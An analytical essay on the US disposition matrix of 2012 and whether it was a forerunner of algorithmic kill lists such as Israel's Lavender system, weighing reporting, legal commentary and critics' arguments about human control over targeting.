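# The US disposition matrix as a precedent for algorithmic kill lists

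## What the disposition matrix was and what is known of it

The disposition matrix was a US counterterrorism database that listed terrorism suspects alongside plans for capturing, prosecuting or killing each one. *The Washington Post* revealed it in October 2012. Some critics of military AI now treat it as the forerunner of algorithmic kill lists, in which software scores or selects the people a state will attack. Israel's Lavender system reportedly did this in Gaza. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what legislators should ask the Defense Department about AI in targeting and its protections for civilians.

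### The database

Almost everything public about the matrix comes from one newspaper article, Greg Miller's *'Disposition matrix' secretly crafted* (2012). It reported that the Obama administration had spent two years building the matrix in secret. The National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), which pools threat data from across the government, did the work under its then director, Michael Leiter.

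A kill list names people whom a state has authorised its forces or agencies to kill, or often to "kill or capture". Before the matrix, the CIA and the military's Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC) each kept one, and the two lists overlapped. Officials told Miller that the matrix would augment these lists, and nothing in his article indicates that it replaced either.

For each suspect, the database held a biography, a location, known associates and affiliated organisations. It also listed the means of dealing with the suspect: extradition requests, sealed indictments (criminal charges that a court temporarily keeps secret), capture operations and drone patrols. Listing these means was new. Officials wanted plans for suspects whom American drones could not reach, which a list of names did not provide.

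They wanted those plans because of what a former official who had helped develop the matrix called "a disposition problem". Disposition here means what finally happens to a suspect, whether death, trial or custody in another country. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA had held suspects in secret prisons abroad. Obama closed the prisons, and after that the government had to scramble to decide what to do with a suspect unless a drone could strike him in Pakistan or Yemen. Military detention offered little help. Robert Chesney, a law professor who read the matrix as a management tool, noted in *Kill Lists, the Disposition Matrix, and the Permanent War* (2012) that almost no new detainees seemed to enter military detention unless US forces captured and held them in Afghanistan.

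The answer was what Miller calls an operational menu, which assigned each agency a role in advance. The former official explained how it would apply to a single suspect. If the man is in Saudi Arabia, the United States picks him up with the Saudis. If he is travelling to join al-Shabaab, the Somali militant group, a US ship can capture him on the way. If he is in Yemen, the United States kills him or has the Yemenis pick him up. Only his location differs between the three cases, and killing is an option only in Yemen. The official added that the United States would not launch a drone strike on a suspect moving through Turkey or Iran.

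Officials would not tell Miller who was on the matrix, but they pointed him to the case of Ahmed Abdulkadir Warsame, an alleged al-Qaeda operative whom US forces had captured off the coast of Yemen in 2011. The United States held Warsame aboard a ship for two months, then handed him to the Justice Department, which charged him in federal court in New York. The former official considered this a classic case of having a captive and no plan for him. In such a case, the matrix was supposed to show which naval vessels were nearby and which charges prosecutors should prepare. Miller does not report that Warsame's name was in the database or that anyone consulted it about him, so although the case shows why officials wanted the matrix, it does not prove that the matrix worked.

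### The approval of names in 2012

Putting a name on a kill list was a different procedure, with its own meetings and its own chain of authority. The White House had just rebuilt it. Until then the Pentagon and the National Security Council had both vetted names, and Admiral Mike Mullen, as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had convened the video conferences. John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, thought that the people who pull the trigger should not run the process, and he took over the chair. By Miller's account it then went as follows:

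1. The White House set the criteria. These were secret, but officials said they turned on obvious questions, such as who led operations and who the key facilitators were. A typical request told the NCTC to list the al-Qaeda operatives in Yemen who were plotting or carrying out attacks on US personnel in the capital, Sanaa.
2. The NCTC culled names that met the criteria from al-Qaeda databases. It had fewer than two dozen analysts working on al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch, while the CIA, JSOC and US Central Command had hundreds. Its influence came from being "the keeper of the criteria", as one former official put it.
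3. Every three months analysts from the CIA, the State Department, JSOC and other bodies met at NCTC headquarters to review the lists. Officials stressed that these meetings had no power to add anyone to a kill list.
4. If nobody objected, and objections were rare, the names went to a panel of National Security Council officials under Brennan. The deputy directors of the CIA and the FBI sat on it, with senior officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the NCTC.
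5. Brennan took the proposals to Obama, who approved the criteria and signed off on strikes outside Pakistan. Inside Pakistan the director of the CIA decided when to fire.

Officials said that when the CIA or JSOC had strong intelligence and little time, they compressed this review but did not skip it. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* summarises a leaked 2013 study of US strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012 that describes further checks closer to the strike. Commanders needed two independent forms of intelligence showing that the target belonged to an approved terrorist group. They also needed seven decision-makers, including the president, to agree, and one dissent halted the operation.

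In a companion article a day after Miller's, Karen DeYoung reported that Brennan was putting all this into a "playbook" that would bind later administrations as well as guide them. Some colleagues worried about how much already depended on him. A former counterterrorism official called him the "single point of failure" in the strategy, and a serving official found the thought of the same apparatus without him "scary".

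DeYoung's article is also one source of the lasting confusion between the database and the process for approving targets. She wrote that the playbook would cover the selection and approval of targets "from the 'disposition matrix'", which makes the database sound like the pool from which officials chose people to kill. Miller is also inconsistent. He introduces the matrix as a "next-generation targeting list" but then describes a store of contingency plans, and he never specifies whether it was among the databases that the NCTC searched for names. Both articles connect the database with the approval process without making the connection clear, and many later writers use one name for both.

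### Personality strikes and signature strikes

The five steps above produced the names needed for personality strikes, which are attacks on identified people whom the government has approved as targets. In a signature strike, the CIA or JSOC attacks people because their behaviour fits a pattern, without knowing who they are. Miller's example of such behaviour is packing a vehicle with explosives. Brennan's review also covered signature strikes, but it examined the criteria for them rather than names. Officials approved a kind of behaviour beforehand, and anyone who displayed it could become a target.

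A database of named suspects has no obvious use in a signature strike, because the target's name is unknown. Citing signature strikes as evidence that the matrix picked people by pattern conflates two practices that are separate in the reporting.

### The limits of the record

Miller's sources were current and former officials from the White House, the Pentagon and the intelligence and counterterrorism agencies. Most of them spoke anonymously, and every description of what the database contained comes from an unnamed source. Leiter, who ran the NCTC while it was developing the matrix, is named, but Miller quotes him only on who chaired a meeting. Spokesmen for the White House, the NCTC and the CIA declined to comment.

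These officials also disagreed about whether the matrix was in use. Some told Miller that the government had not implemented it because it was too cumbersome. Others, including officials in the White House, Congress and the intelligence agencies, called it a blueprint that could help the United States adapt as al-Qaeda changed, but that describes its potential and doesn't show that it was in use. The database was at least partly filled in, since the former official who explained the menu said it had included people in Yemen, Pakistan and Afghanistan. There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone using it to decide what to do with a suspect.

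No official document supplies the missing details. At the time, the government was refusing in court to confirm or deny that the CIA had a drone programme. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU 2012), which was suing the CIA for records, sent the *Post* articles to the appeals court that November and accused the administration of a campaign of "selective disclosure". It said officials discussed the programme with reporters while government lawyers argued that merely acknowledging it would endanger national security. The complaint applies to the matrix too. The public knows about it from what certain officials chose to tell a journalist in the weeks before a presidential election, and has no official document to check their account against.

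Miller describes no algorithm that selects names, and he mentions no scores or predictive model. In his account, people at the White House write the criteria, the NCTC culls the names and a series of committees reviews them. He does not report what software the NCTC's analysts used for the culling, so a program could have ranked or filtered candidates for them, but the article gives no evidence that one did.

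### What became of the matrix

Jutta Weber (2024), in *»Eine sorgfältig konstruierte Maschine der Gewalt«*, a German article on algorithmic warfare, writes that Donald Trump abolished the matrix and that Joe Biden brought it back in modified form. Her only source for this is *Joe Biden's Disposition Matrix*, an October 2022 piece by the journalist Spencer Ackerman in Forever Wars. Ackerman uses "Disposition Matrix" to mean the internal procedures for approving strikes that the Obama White House put in writing in 2013. By his account, Trump scrapped those procedures and Biden revived them. He reports nothing about what happened to the NCTC's database. Weber describes the matrix as a database that software can search, so she mistakenly applies Ackerman's history of the procedures to the database.

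The rules are now public in redacted form. The first set is the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013). Obama published a summary that May, but the government released the 18-page text only after an ACLU lawsuit, according to The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016). Outside war zones, the rules allowed the government to kill an identified person only if he posed a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans and capture was not feasible. They also required "near certainty" that he was present and that no non-combatant would be harmed. The head of the agency proposing the strike could approve it if the other department heads agreed unanimously and the president had been informed. Disagreements, and any proposal to kill an American, went to the president. A separate section covered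 targets other than identified people, such as vehicle bombs.

One part of the 2013 rules resembles the matrix because it also covers what to do with a suspect. If time allowed before a capture, an "Interagency Disposition Planning Group" was to weigh the strengths and weaknesses of each option. Custody in a third country was the first choice and prosecution the second, and no new detainees could be sent to Guantánamo. The group may well have worked from the NCTC's database, but the unredacted text mentions neither a matrix nor a database, so the link remains a guess.

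Trump replaced these rules with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). Agencies could seek approval for a "persistent campaign" of strikes, and their proposals did not have to distinguish identified individuals from other targets. The new rules kept a section on what to do with captives and a looser form of review across departments. The unredacted text contains no indication that Trump also shut down a database.

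Biden's version followed in October 2022, and his administration released part of it the next summer (Kokotakis, 2023, *Biden Administration Declassifies Two Counterterrorism Memorandums*). The White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations* returned approval of individual names to the president. The NCTC was to write an intelligence assessment of each proposed target, and National Security Council staff were to keep the record of approved names and update it as the president added or removed people. The Biden White House therefore certainly kept a kill list, but nothing in the unredacted text connects it with the NCTC's matrix.

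The memorandum also restricted signature strikes, which target unidentified people, but did not ban them. An agency that wanted to attack anyone other than an approved, identified individual needed a "variance", which the president could grant case by case or in advance as part of a plan for a particular country. Forever Wars relays a *New York Times* report that the memorandum did away with signature strikes, which goes further than the text.

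Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 30 January 2025 and reinstated his own 2017 rules, which have applied since, according to the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026). Within weeks Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom to decide whom to strike. A senior defence official told CBS News that the streamlined process could weaken terrorist groups faster but raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths. The disposition matrix does not appear in the 2026 report or in the rules before it. The NCTC may still run the database under that name or another, may have merged it into a larger system, or may never have finished it.

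## The case that the matrix was a forerunner of algorithmic kill lists

Critics who call the matrix a forerunner argue that the US government put people it might kill into a searchable database, that the agency in charge was also collecting personal data in bulk, and that this arrangement leads sooner or later to software finding the names. They cite Lavender as evidence of that outcome. Their argument does not depend on software having chosen the matrix's names in 2012.

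### Surveillance data and the NCTC

The first critics focused on the agency that built the matrix, the NCTC. Seven months before Miller's article, the attorney general, the director of national intelligence and the NCTC's director had loosened the center's rules on data about Americans. Under the old rules, it had to find and discard information on innocent people within 180 days, which discouraged it from taking in large databases, according to the ACLU's *The Biggest New Spying Program You’ve Probably Never Heard Of* (2012). The new rules let it keep such information for up to five years. They also allowed data mining, in which software searches large datasets for patterns nobody specified in advance. Analysts could now look for people who resembled terrorists as well as for records on a known suspect.

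After Miller's article appeared, the ACLU's Massachusetts branch noted in Privacy SOS's *National Counterterrorism Center operates “Disposition Matrix” and knows everything about you* that the agency mining data on most people in the United States had also designed the database of people to capture or kill. The post did not claim that the mined data went into the database, but it called for the government to explain how the two operations "intertwine". It was right to be cautious, because the rules covered data on Americans, while the suspects whom officials described to Miller were in countries such as Yemen and Pakistan. The NCTC clearly wanted to mine data, but nobody has shown that it did so to fill the matrix.

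Miller had reported that the matrix listed each suspect's known associates. William Binney, a former National Security Agency (NSA) official turned whistle-blower, expected officials to use phone numbers and addresses to map a suspect's relationships, and then to treat the people on the map as suspects too. "They're using metadata to target people," he said in Truthdig's *NSA Whistle-Blower*. Metadata is data about a communication, such as who called whom and when, without its content. Binney argued that such targeting, without more substantial evidence, came close to random killing.

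He seems to have reasoned from the newspaper's description and his knowledge of surveillance, because the interview contains no sign that he had seen the matrix. A record of a man's associates also helps in planning his arrest, so its presence in the database does not prove that the associates became targets.

Truthdig also quotes the journalist Glenn Greenwald, who predicted, largely correctly, that how officials generated suspects and selected targets "will undoubtedly be kept completely secret".

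### Why a database would produce more targets

Jutta Weber, a German scholar of technology, turned these suspicions into a theory in *Keep Adding. Kill Lists, Drone Warfare and the Politics of Databases* (2016) and the 2024 article on algorithmic warfare. She claims that the way the matrix stored and searched data pushed the government towards more suspects, whatever officials intended.

Weber first describes the matrix as a flexible database that mixes structured and unstructured data, so that analysts can keep adding different kinds of material and data-mining software can search all of it. In a traditional database, by contrast, someone decides beforehand what each column will hold.

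Such software finds correlations without establishing what causes them. If many known militants changed their phones often, someone else who changes phones often will look suspicious, even if he does so only because he loses them. The method assumes that past correlations will recur, and larger datasets contain more correlations to find. Weber concludes that the logic of data mining, along with political decisions, drove the US government to centralise its lists in the matrix.

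There is no agreed definition of a terrorist, and US agencies use several, so analysts have no precise profile to search for. Because they are also afraid of missing the next attacker, they set their search criteria very wide, and the lists fill up with people who have done nothing. The ACLU made a related point about the NCTC in 2012, citing a National Academy of Sciences finding that data mining for terrorists was scientifically "not feasible".

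Weber's best illustration is contact tracing. The more often someone is in touch with a suspect, the more suspicious he becomes, even if he is a cousin or friend. She writes, without citing a source, that analysts' searches for the matrix often went two or three steps out from a suspect. If everyone had 40 contacts and none overlapped, two steps would reach about 1,600 people and three steps about 64,000.

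She considers the resulting mistakes inherent in systems that search by trial and error, where a failed search becomes a reason to collect more data, rather than early problems that will pass. Critics of Lavender still make similar arguments. In September 2026 the German site netzpolitik.org published an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak titled *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*.

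Weber's theory is weakest at its starting point. In 2024 she wrote only that data-mining algorithms *can* search the matrix, which does not show that anyone used them to fill it. She had made a stronger claim in the abstract of a 2016 conference paper, *Find, Fix, Finish*, which presents the matrix as a kill list that big-data analytics had helped produce.

Her main example of a swollen list is the FBI's Terrorist Screening Database, which she says officials used in compiling the matrix. It holds about two million people, but it is a watchlist and doesn't authorise anyone to kill them. Tens of thousands of people complained about being on the list, and 98 per cent of them were false positives, wrongly marked because their names resembled someone else's. The same mistake would happen on a list typed by hand, so her error figures don't show that data mining was at fault.

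In *Drones as Techno-legal Assemblages*, Adam Smith (2022) writes that the United States fed the matrix mostly with mobile phone data, and that computer analysis determined the most important targets before a committee under the president decided whom to kill. If this were true, it would settle the argument, because the matrix would already have been an algorithmic kill list, with a committee making the final decisions.

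Smith's source is a 2014 article by two geographers, Ian Shaw and Majed Akhter. Weber quotes the same article, but the passage she quotes describes a database that lists people alongside the resources needed to kill or capture them. Neither that passage nor Miller mentions ranking by computer. Without better support, Smith's sentence is weak evidence.

### Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call published *Lavender*, in which the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) described a system where software selects the names for a kill list. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. The Israeli army denies that it keeps such a list or uses AI to decide who is a militant.

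According to the officers, developers first gave Lavender data on known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned which characteristics these men shared, then looked for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone above it became a potential target. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and lists features that might raise a rating, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing address.

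In earlier wars, the army classed only senior commanders as "human targets", whom it would bomb in their homes, and officers vetted each one individually. After Hamas led the attack of 7 October 2023, the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's armed wing. It did not have enough officers to vet tens of thousands of people, so it turned to Lavender. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names that Lavender had picked and found that it was right about affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name.

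At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, checking only that it was a man. At that pace, a single officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours. If the error rate in the sample held across the list, some 3,700 of the people on it did not belong to the group the army was trying to kill. The software's false positives included police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who had the same name as a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one.

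The real error rate may have been higher, because the threshold for targeting was sometimes lowered. The same officer told Abraham that superiors shouted at his team for more targets, and that on days when they ran short "we attacked at a lower threshold". At lower thresholds, Lavender flagged more police and civil defence staff. Another source said that developers had trained the software partly on employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. It could therefore have learned to treat ordinary civilian patterns of communication as signs of militancy.

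### From the matrix to Lavender

In "From the 'Disposition Matrix' to 'Lavender'", a section of her 2024 article, Weber writes that reading Abraham gave her déjà vu. She recognised the use of data mining and machine learning to find traits supposedly typical of an enemy, and the lack of any clear definition of that enemy. She also argues that both systems speed up killing by identifying more targets faster.

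Abraham's reporting supports one part of Weber's theory very well. In Gaza, according to his sources, commanders wanted more names, officers loosened the definition of a militant, and the software supplied the extra names. This is close to the mechanism Weber had described, but it is evidence about Lavender. No comparable witness has described anyone lowering a threshold for the matrix, or said that the matrix had one.

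Weber hedges at several points. She writes that the American and Israeli methods "seem" to have parallels. When she explains Lavender's errors, she writes that researchers "presumably" analysed social media, as she says they did for the matrix. She also allows that the army may be telling the truth that Lavender is only a simple database. Even then, she argues, vague categories would greatly increase the number of suspects and put more innocent people at risk.

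This fallback makes her argument harder to refute, but the argument then establishes much less. If a simple database with vague categories can cause the harm, the main problem is the definitions people write. The matrix could then still be a precedent for Lavender, but only for its careless criteria, which armies could apply without any algorithm.

She is much less cautious about the longer history. She sees an obvious continuum from Igloo White in the Vietnam War, through the drone wars, to Lavender. Igloo White was a chain of sensors whose signals US analysts turned into targets for air strikes. She sees continuity in how armies identify and think about an enemy, but does not claim that Israel copied the matrix, or that software or staff passed from one project to the other.

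### A longer line of descent

Medea Benjamin and Nicolas Davies, two American anti-war writers, also look back to Vietnam. In an essay for Common Dreams responding to Abraham's investigation, they argue that Lavender is new but that the United States has a long history of using kill lists like the ones it generates. Their account begins even earlier, with a German intelligence unit in the Second World War that had no computers and tortured Soviet prisoners for names. After the war, the United States took in the unit's chief, and the CIA learned some of his methods.

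During the Phoenix Program, the campaign to destroy the communist shadow government in South Vietnam, an intelligence centre in Saigon fed thousands of names into an IBM 1401 computer, along with each person's location and supposed role. Miller's sources said these kinds of details were among those the matrix recorded. The CIA credited Phoenix with killing 26,369 officials of the communist-led National Liberation Front, and Americans who took part reported killing the wrong people in many cases.

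The closest parallel to Lavender in the essay is a different American database, which JSOC compiled under General Stanley McChrystal from numbers in captured mobile phones in Iraq and Afghanistan. JSOC used it to generate targets for night raids and air strikes. In Afghanistan the raids rose from 20 a month in May 2009 to as many as 40 a night by April 2011. Benjamin and Davies argue that this happened for the same reason as in Gaza: the military took a system for tracking a few senior commanders and applied it to anyone with a suspected link to the enemy. Two senior US commanders told *The Washington Post* that only half the raids hit the right house or person.

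Benjamin and Davies discuss the matrix in one sentence, writing that Obama and his advisers met every week to choose targets and used the matrix "to provide technological cover for their life and death decisions". Their accusation differs from Smith's. If the computer was only cover, people were choosing the targets and the database made their choices look more rigorous than they were.

Sebastian Ben Daniel (2026) makes a similar argument about Israel in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, writing that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. The matrix could therefore be a forerunner in how governments justify killing, even if it never selected anyone. But the database was secret, so it could do little to justify strikes to the public and at most could have reassured the officials themselves. Neither Benjamin and Davies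 nor Miller cites an official who used it to defend a strike.

Benjamin and Davies also write in the essay that, according to "reports", 90 per cent of the people whom Obama's drones killed in Pakistan were innocent civilians. Estimates from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which tracked US drone strikes, put the civilian share much lower. Suchman, Follis and Weber (2017) note in *Tracking and Targeting* that, by August 2017, the Bureau estimated that the strikes it had recorded in all countries had killed between 6,562 and 9,561 people, of whom 753 to 1,427 were civilians. Civilians therefore made up between 8 per cent of the dead (the lowest civilian count divided by the highest total) and 22 per cent (the highest civilian count divided by the lowest total).

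Those totals cover more than Pakistan and more than Obama's presidency, so the test is rough. But on the Bureau's numbers, 90 per cent could be right only if his drones had killed fewer than 1,600 people in Pakistan, under a quarter of the lowest worldwide total. The Bureau may have missed civilians whom nobody identified, but it would have had to miss a great many for the 90 per cent figure to be right, so that figure is probably far too high.

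### Who names the matrix

Weber (2024) and Benjamin and Davies (2024) explicitly trace Lavender back to the matrix. Other writers cite the drone war as a precedent without singling out the database. E-International Relations' *Death by Data* argues that algorithms were already making life-and-death decisions in Pakistan and Yemen. *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (April 2025) describes armed drones as having enabled the wider turn to algorithmic warfare. Fitzgerald's (2025) article, also called *Death by Data*, opens with a remark by Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA: "We kill people based on metadata." It is unclear how often anyone has explicitly made the comparison with the matrix since 2024.

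Spencer Ackerman put the disposition matrix in the title of his 2022 article on Biden's rules for strikes, but he did not mention it when Abraham's investigation came out. In Forever Wars' *Kill Lists In The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, he quoted Hayden and called Lavender "an AI for Signature Strikes". Signature strikes pick out strangers by their behaviour, which is much closer than the matrix to what Lavender reportedly does when it rates the population of Gaza. Lavender resembles the matrix only afterwards, once there is a list of individuals to find.

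## The case that the matrix was a planning tool run by people

The opposing case began the day Miller's article reached the front page, when Chesney, the law professor who called the matrix a "management tool", described the headline's focus on it as "a bit of a red herring". The United States could already kill suspects, try them in civilian courts or military commissions, hand them to other countries, or help those countries capture them. Chesney argued that the matrix helped officials carry out this existing policy more efficiently, but was not the policy itself and did not determine it.

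He considered such a tool good, even critical, because officials in different departments need the same up-to-date picture of what is practically, legally and diplomatically possible when a suspect turns up. This is also an answer to critics who think the matrix drove the killing. An official who knows that prosecutors have a sealed indictment ready and that a ship is nearby has an alternative to a missile strike. The matrix might therefore have led to fewer deaths, if officials ever used it.

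Human rights groups described the matrix very differently. The ACLU called it the government's "death database", and Amnesty International USA said it amounted to "a hit list". Those labels suit the CIA and JSOC kill lists better than a database that also held extradition requests. Byman and Wittes (2013) took a view closer to Chesney's in *Flowchart*. The government had not explained how it chose between the strategies in the database, so they inferred a rough flowchart from its past actions.

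Chesney had no inside knowledge and relied on the same newspaper article as the critics. He wrote within hours of reading it and said he would need to reread it to be sure it contained no new policy. His distinction between tool and policy is also a little too sharp, since officials may choose an option more often once it is easy to carry out. He did think other parts of the article mattered, especially the White House's growing control over targeting and the officials' expectation that the killing would go on for at least another decade.

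His distinction matters for the comparison with Lavender, although he was not writing about AI. Lavender reportedly helped to decide whom to attack, whereas officials described the matrix as helping with a later decision about what to do with someone they already suspected. If people wrote the criteria and approved the names, as Miller reported, the matrix is a better example of human control than of its loss. The lists were also short enough for a committee to discuss every name. Officials put the Yemen list at 10 to 15 people and the Pakistan list at fewer than ten, while Lavender reportedly marked about 37,000.

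Human control is a low bar, however. A committee can write loose criteria and approve the wrong man without any help from software.

### The officials' defence

Officials in 2012 went further than Chesney, claiming that people were in control and that this control restrained the agencies. A senior official told DeYoung that the CIA saw Brennan as "a rein, a constrainer", who used his knowledge of intelligence work to pick apart arguments for expansion. By several accounts, he struggled to cut down the growing target lists in Yemen. Another official credited him with having "forced a much better process at the CIA and the Defense Department".

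The New York Times' *Obama rushed to codify drone strikes* (2012) gives some support to this view. Its sources said the Defense Department and the CIA kept pressing for more freedom to strike, while Brennan and officials from the Justice and State Departments argued for restraint. If that is right, the review was more than a formality, because the agencies with the drones had to persuade people who wanted fewer strikes.

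Some legal scholars defended the paperwork. In Lawfare's *Kill-List Baseball Cards and the Targeting Paper Trail*, Gregory McNeal described how analysts built a folder on each target, lawyers signed off on lists, and staff uploaded briefing materials to secure databases. He thought this formal, documented process lent itself to accountability. Kenneth Anderson, a law professor, wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy (2012) that the demand for accountability pushes governments towards bureaucracy. He argued that anyone who accepts that the United States may use force against terrorists can hardly object when officials prepare dossiers and meet to discuss them.

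This is a good answer to people who objected to committees as such. But a paper trail makes officials accountable only to those who can read it, and in 2012 the government was fighting in court to keep these records secret.

The officials also told Miller they had found an approach so sound "bureaucratically, legally and morally" that later administrations would follow it. According to The New York Times, work on the rules sped up before the 2012 election because Obama might lose. One official said there was concern that "the levers might no longer be in our hands", and that Obama did not want to leave his successor an "amorphous" programme. The work slowed after he won. The hurry suggests that officials did not trust the process to restrain the next president unless they wrote it down.

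Writing it down did not restrain Trump either, since he replaced Obama's rules in 2017 and Biden's in 2025. The ACLU pointed out in *Trump’s Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents’ Unchecked License to Kill* that the published 2017 rules did not mention "areas outside of active hostilities", the places where Obama's stricter limits had applied. Anderson wrote in 2012 that a lasting settlement required Congress and the executive to agree on at least some of these matters, and he was not optimistic that they would. The review may well have restrained the CIA while Brennan ran it, but it could restrain later presidents only as long as they chose to keep it.

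### The Israeli army's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) defends Lavender in much the same way, saying that the computer holds information and people make the decisions. In 2024, the IDF told *The Guardian* that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources to give analysts up-to-date information on the military operatives of terrorist organisations. The IDF said it was not a list of confirmed operatives who could be attacked, and denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one.

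The IDF (2024) described the procedure behind these claims in a longer account, last updated on 19 October 2026. Its orders require a trained analyst to identify every target and an authorised intelligence officer to approve it. After someone has assessed the military advantage and civilian harm expected from that particular attack, an operational commander, who is never the analyst, decides whether to strike. Analysts may not treat a person as a target solely because he is in Lavender. The army says that Lavender draws on intelligence analysts have already gathered and assessed, and that it makes mistakes less likely by making relevant information easier to find.

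Much of this would also fit Chesney's account of the matrix. If it is accurate, Lavender is not an algorithmic kill list, and critics who trace it to the matrix are comparing two databases, neither of which selected targets.

But the army is describing what its orders require. It does not report how long analysts spent on each name or how often they rejected one. The officers who spoke to Abraham complained that checks took seconds. If reviewers routinely accept the names in a database, its contents determine the decision in practice, whatever the orders require.

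The war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott argues in *Expedient or Reckless?* that the army's and the officers' accounts could both be true. He suggests that the army is correctly describing what it designed its tools to do, while the officers are describing what soldiers did with them after 7 October 2023, when they began using software for collating intelligence to validate targets. He notes that the Israeli air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour.

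A former military lawyer named Cox objected in the comments that armies cannot always have a lawyer review every target, and that Elliott had accepted anonymous sources without question. His point about sources is fair, but it applies equally to the unnamed officials who praised Brennan.

Elliott also goes too far when he writes that the two sides agree on what the software does. He infers that Lavender classified people by attributes chosen in advance. The army denies having software that predicts who is a terrorist, while Abraham's sources described such software. One of these accounts must be wrong, even if Elliott is right about how soldiers used the tool.

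A busy official might also have simply followed a matrix recommendation such as "If in Yemen, kill", but a colleague would have written it and could explain the reasons for it. Officers who adopted Lavender's lists reportedly did not have to find out why the software had picked someone, and they could not have learned the reason from a score alone.

In Programmable Mutter's *AI is a bureaucratic technology. So is fighting war*, the political scientist Henry Farrell worries less about autonomous robots than about "pseudo-autonomous systems embedded in bureaucracies". If he is right, knowing that a person gave the final approval reveals little unless we also know what kind of organisation that person worked in and what they had learned there to treat as routine.

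### A precedent in administration

Some critics can accept that no algorithm chose the names and still regard the matrix as a precedent. They object to the administrative system around it. They argue that killing from lists had become permanent, centralised, secret and routine, so a later government with better software would only need to speed it up. This argument combines points from several writers, most of whom were not thinking about AI.

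Paul Pillar, a former deputy director of the CIA's counterterrorism center, told Miller that a tactic the government relies on starts to become the core of its strategy, and that institutionalising targeted killing "does cross a threshold that makes it harder to cross back". He was largely right. Every set of rules since then has allowed the government to kill suspects outside war zones, and presidents have found it much easier to drop the restrictions than to give up the practice.

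The ACLU objected to the lack of due process, the fair legal procedure that a government owes someone before punishing him. Hina Shamsi, who directed its National Security Project, said the *Post* article disproved the idea that killing outside armed conflict was a narrow exception for emergencies. She argued that without due process, nobody could be assured that the people in the database were a concrete and imminent threat. Human approval of the names does not answer her objection, because the officials, however careful, were not a court, and the process Miller describes gives no role to a judge or the suspect.

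Anderson saw the same process as ordinary wartime targeting, and he agreed with the attorney general that even an American citizen is not always entitled to a hearing before a judge. The disagreement over the process is about whether the United States was at war with a suspect in Yemen in 2012, which better information about the database would not resolve.

*Predator Empire* (Shaw, 2013) argued that the White House made drone warfare seem legitimate by presenting it as a bureaucratic task that officials managed with the matrix. Strikes spread across the world while the power to order them became concentrated in the executive branch. Shaw thought the matrix and Brennan's playbook set "a permanent precedent" for killings by the CIA, outside the law that governs the military.

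Shaw overstates what the matrix was when he calls it a list of suspects "targeted for elimination". But he doesn't claim that software chose the suspects. He mentions "algorithmic calculations" only when he discusses signature strikes.

Spencer Ackerman suggested in Forever Wars that such a process might make killing easier to approve. Officials who trust the procedure may assume any name it produces is a legitimate target, and others may approve a strike because they fear blame if a man they spared goes on to kill someone. Yet in the same article Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, summed up the review as "You Must Explain Yourself". Agencies no longer have to do so when a president abolishes the process.

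The link to software comes from Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* (2026), an essay by Kevin T. Baker about the US bombing of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. The attack killed between 175 and 180 people, most of them girls aged seven to twelve. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as a military facility in a database it had not updated since at least 2013. The military processed that data with Maven, a targeting platform built by Palantir. Journalists asked whether the chatbot Claude had chosen the school. According to Longreads (2026), the essay argues that this question obscures the human decision to take people out of the process.

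Baker argues that every bureaucracy depends on people who notice when its categories no longer fit a case, often in the meetings and reports that reformers regard as waste. About 2,000 people worked on targeting during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In later exercises, 20 soldiers using Maven handled the same volume. By 2024 the goal was 1,000 decisions an hour, which would give each of those soldiers 72 seconds per decision. Baker calls the result "encoded bureaucracy", in which the rules remain but hardly anyone has time to question how they apply.

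People working without AI made similar mistakes. In 1999 CIA analysts tried to locate a Yugoslav government office from outdated maps, and each later review relied on the one before it. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy instead, killing three journalists.

Baker never mentions the disposition matrix, and the school was a building in a database, not a person on a kill list. He and Shaw also implicitly disagree about committees. Shaw thinks they helped make killing routine, while Baker values such meetings because someone might use them to stop a mistake. Both can be right if the list remains after the meetings end. That can happen without any software, as it did when Trump delegated strike decisions to commanders.

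Anyone who accepts this view has to give up the claims that the matrix scored people and that Lavender descends from it technically. The CIA and JSOC kill lists and the quarterly reviews also become better evidence of routine killing than the matrix, a database of contingency plans that officials may never have used. It is still possible to argue that a government with a standing list, written criteria and regular meetings to approve names can bring in software to choose those names without ever debating whether it should kill from lists.

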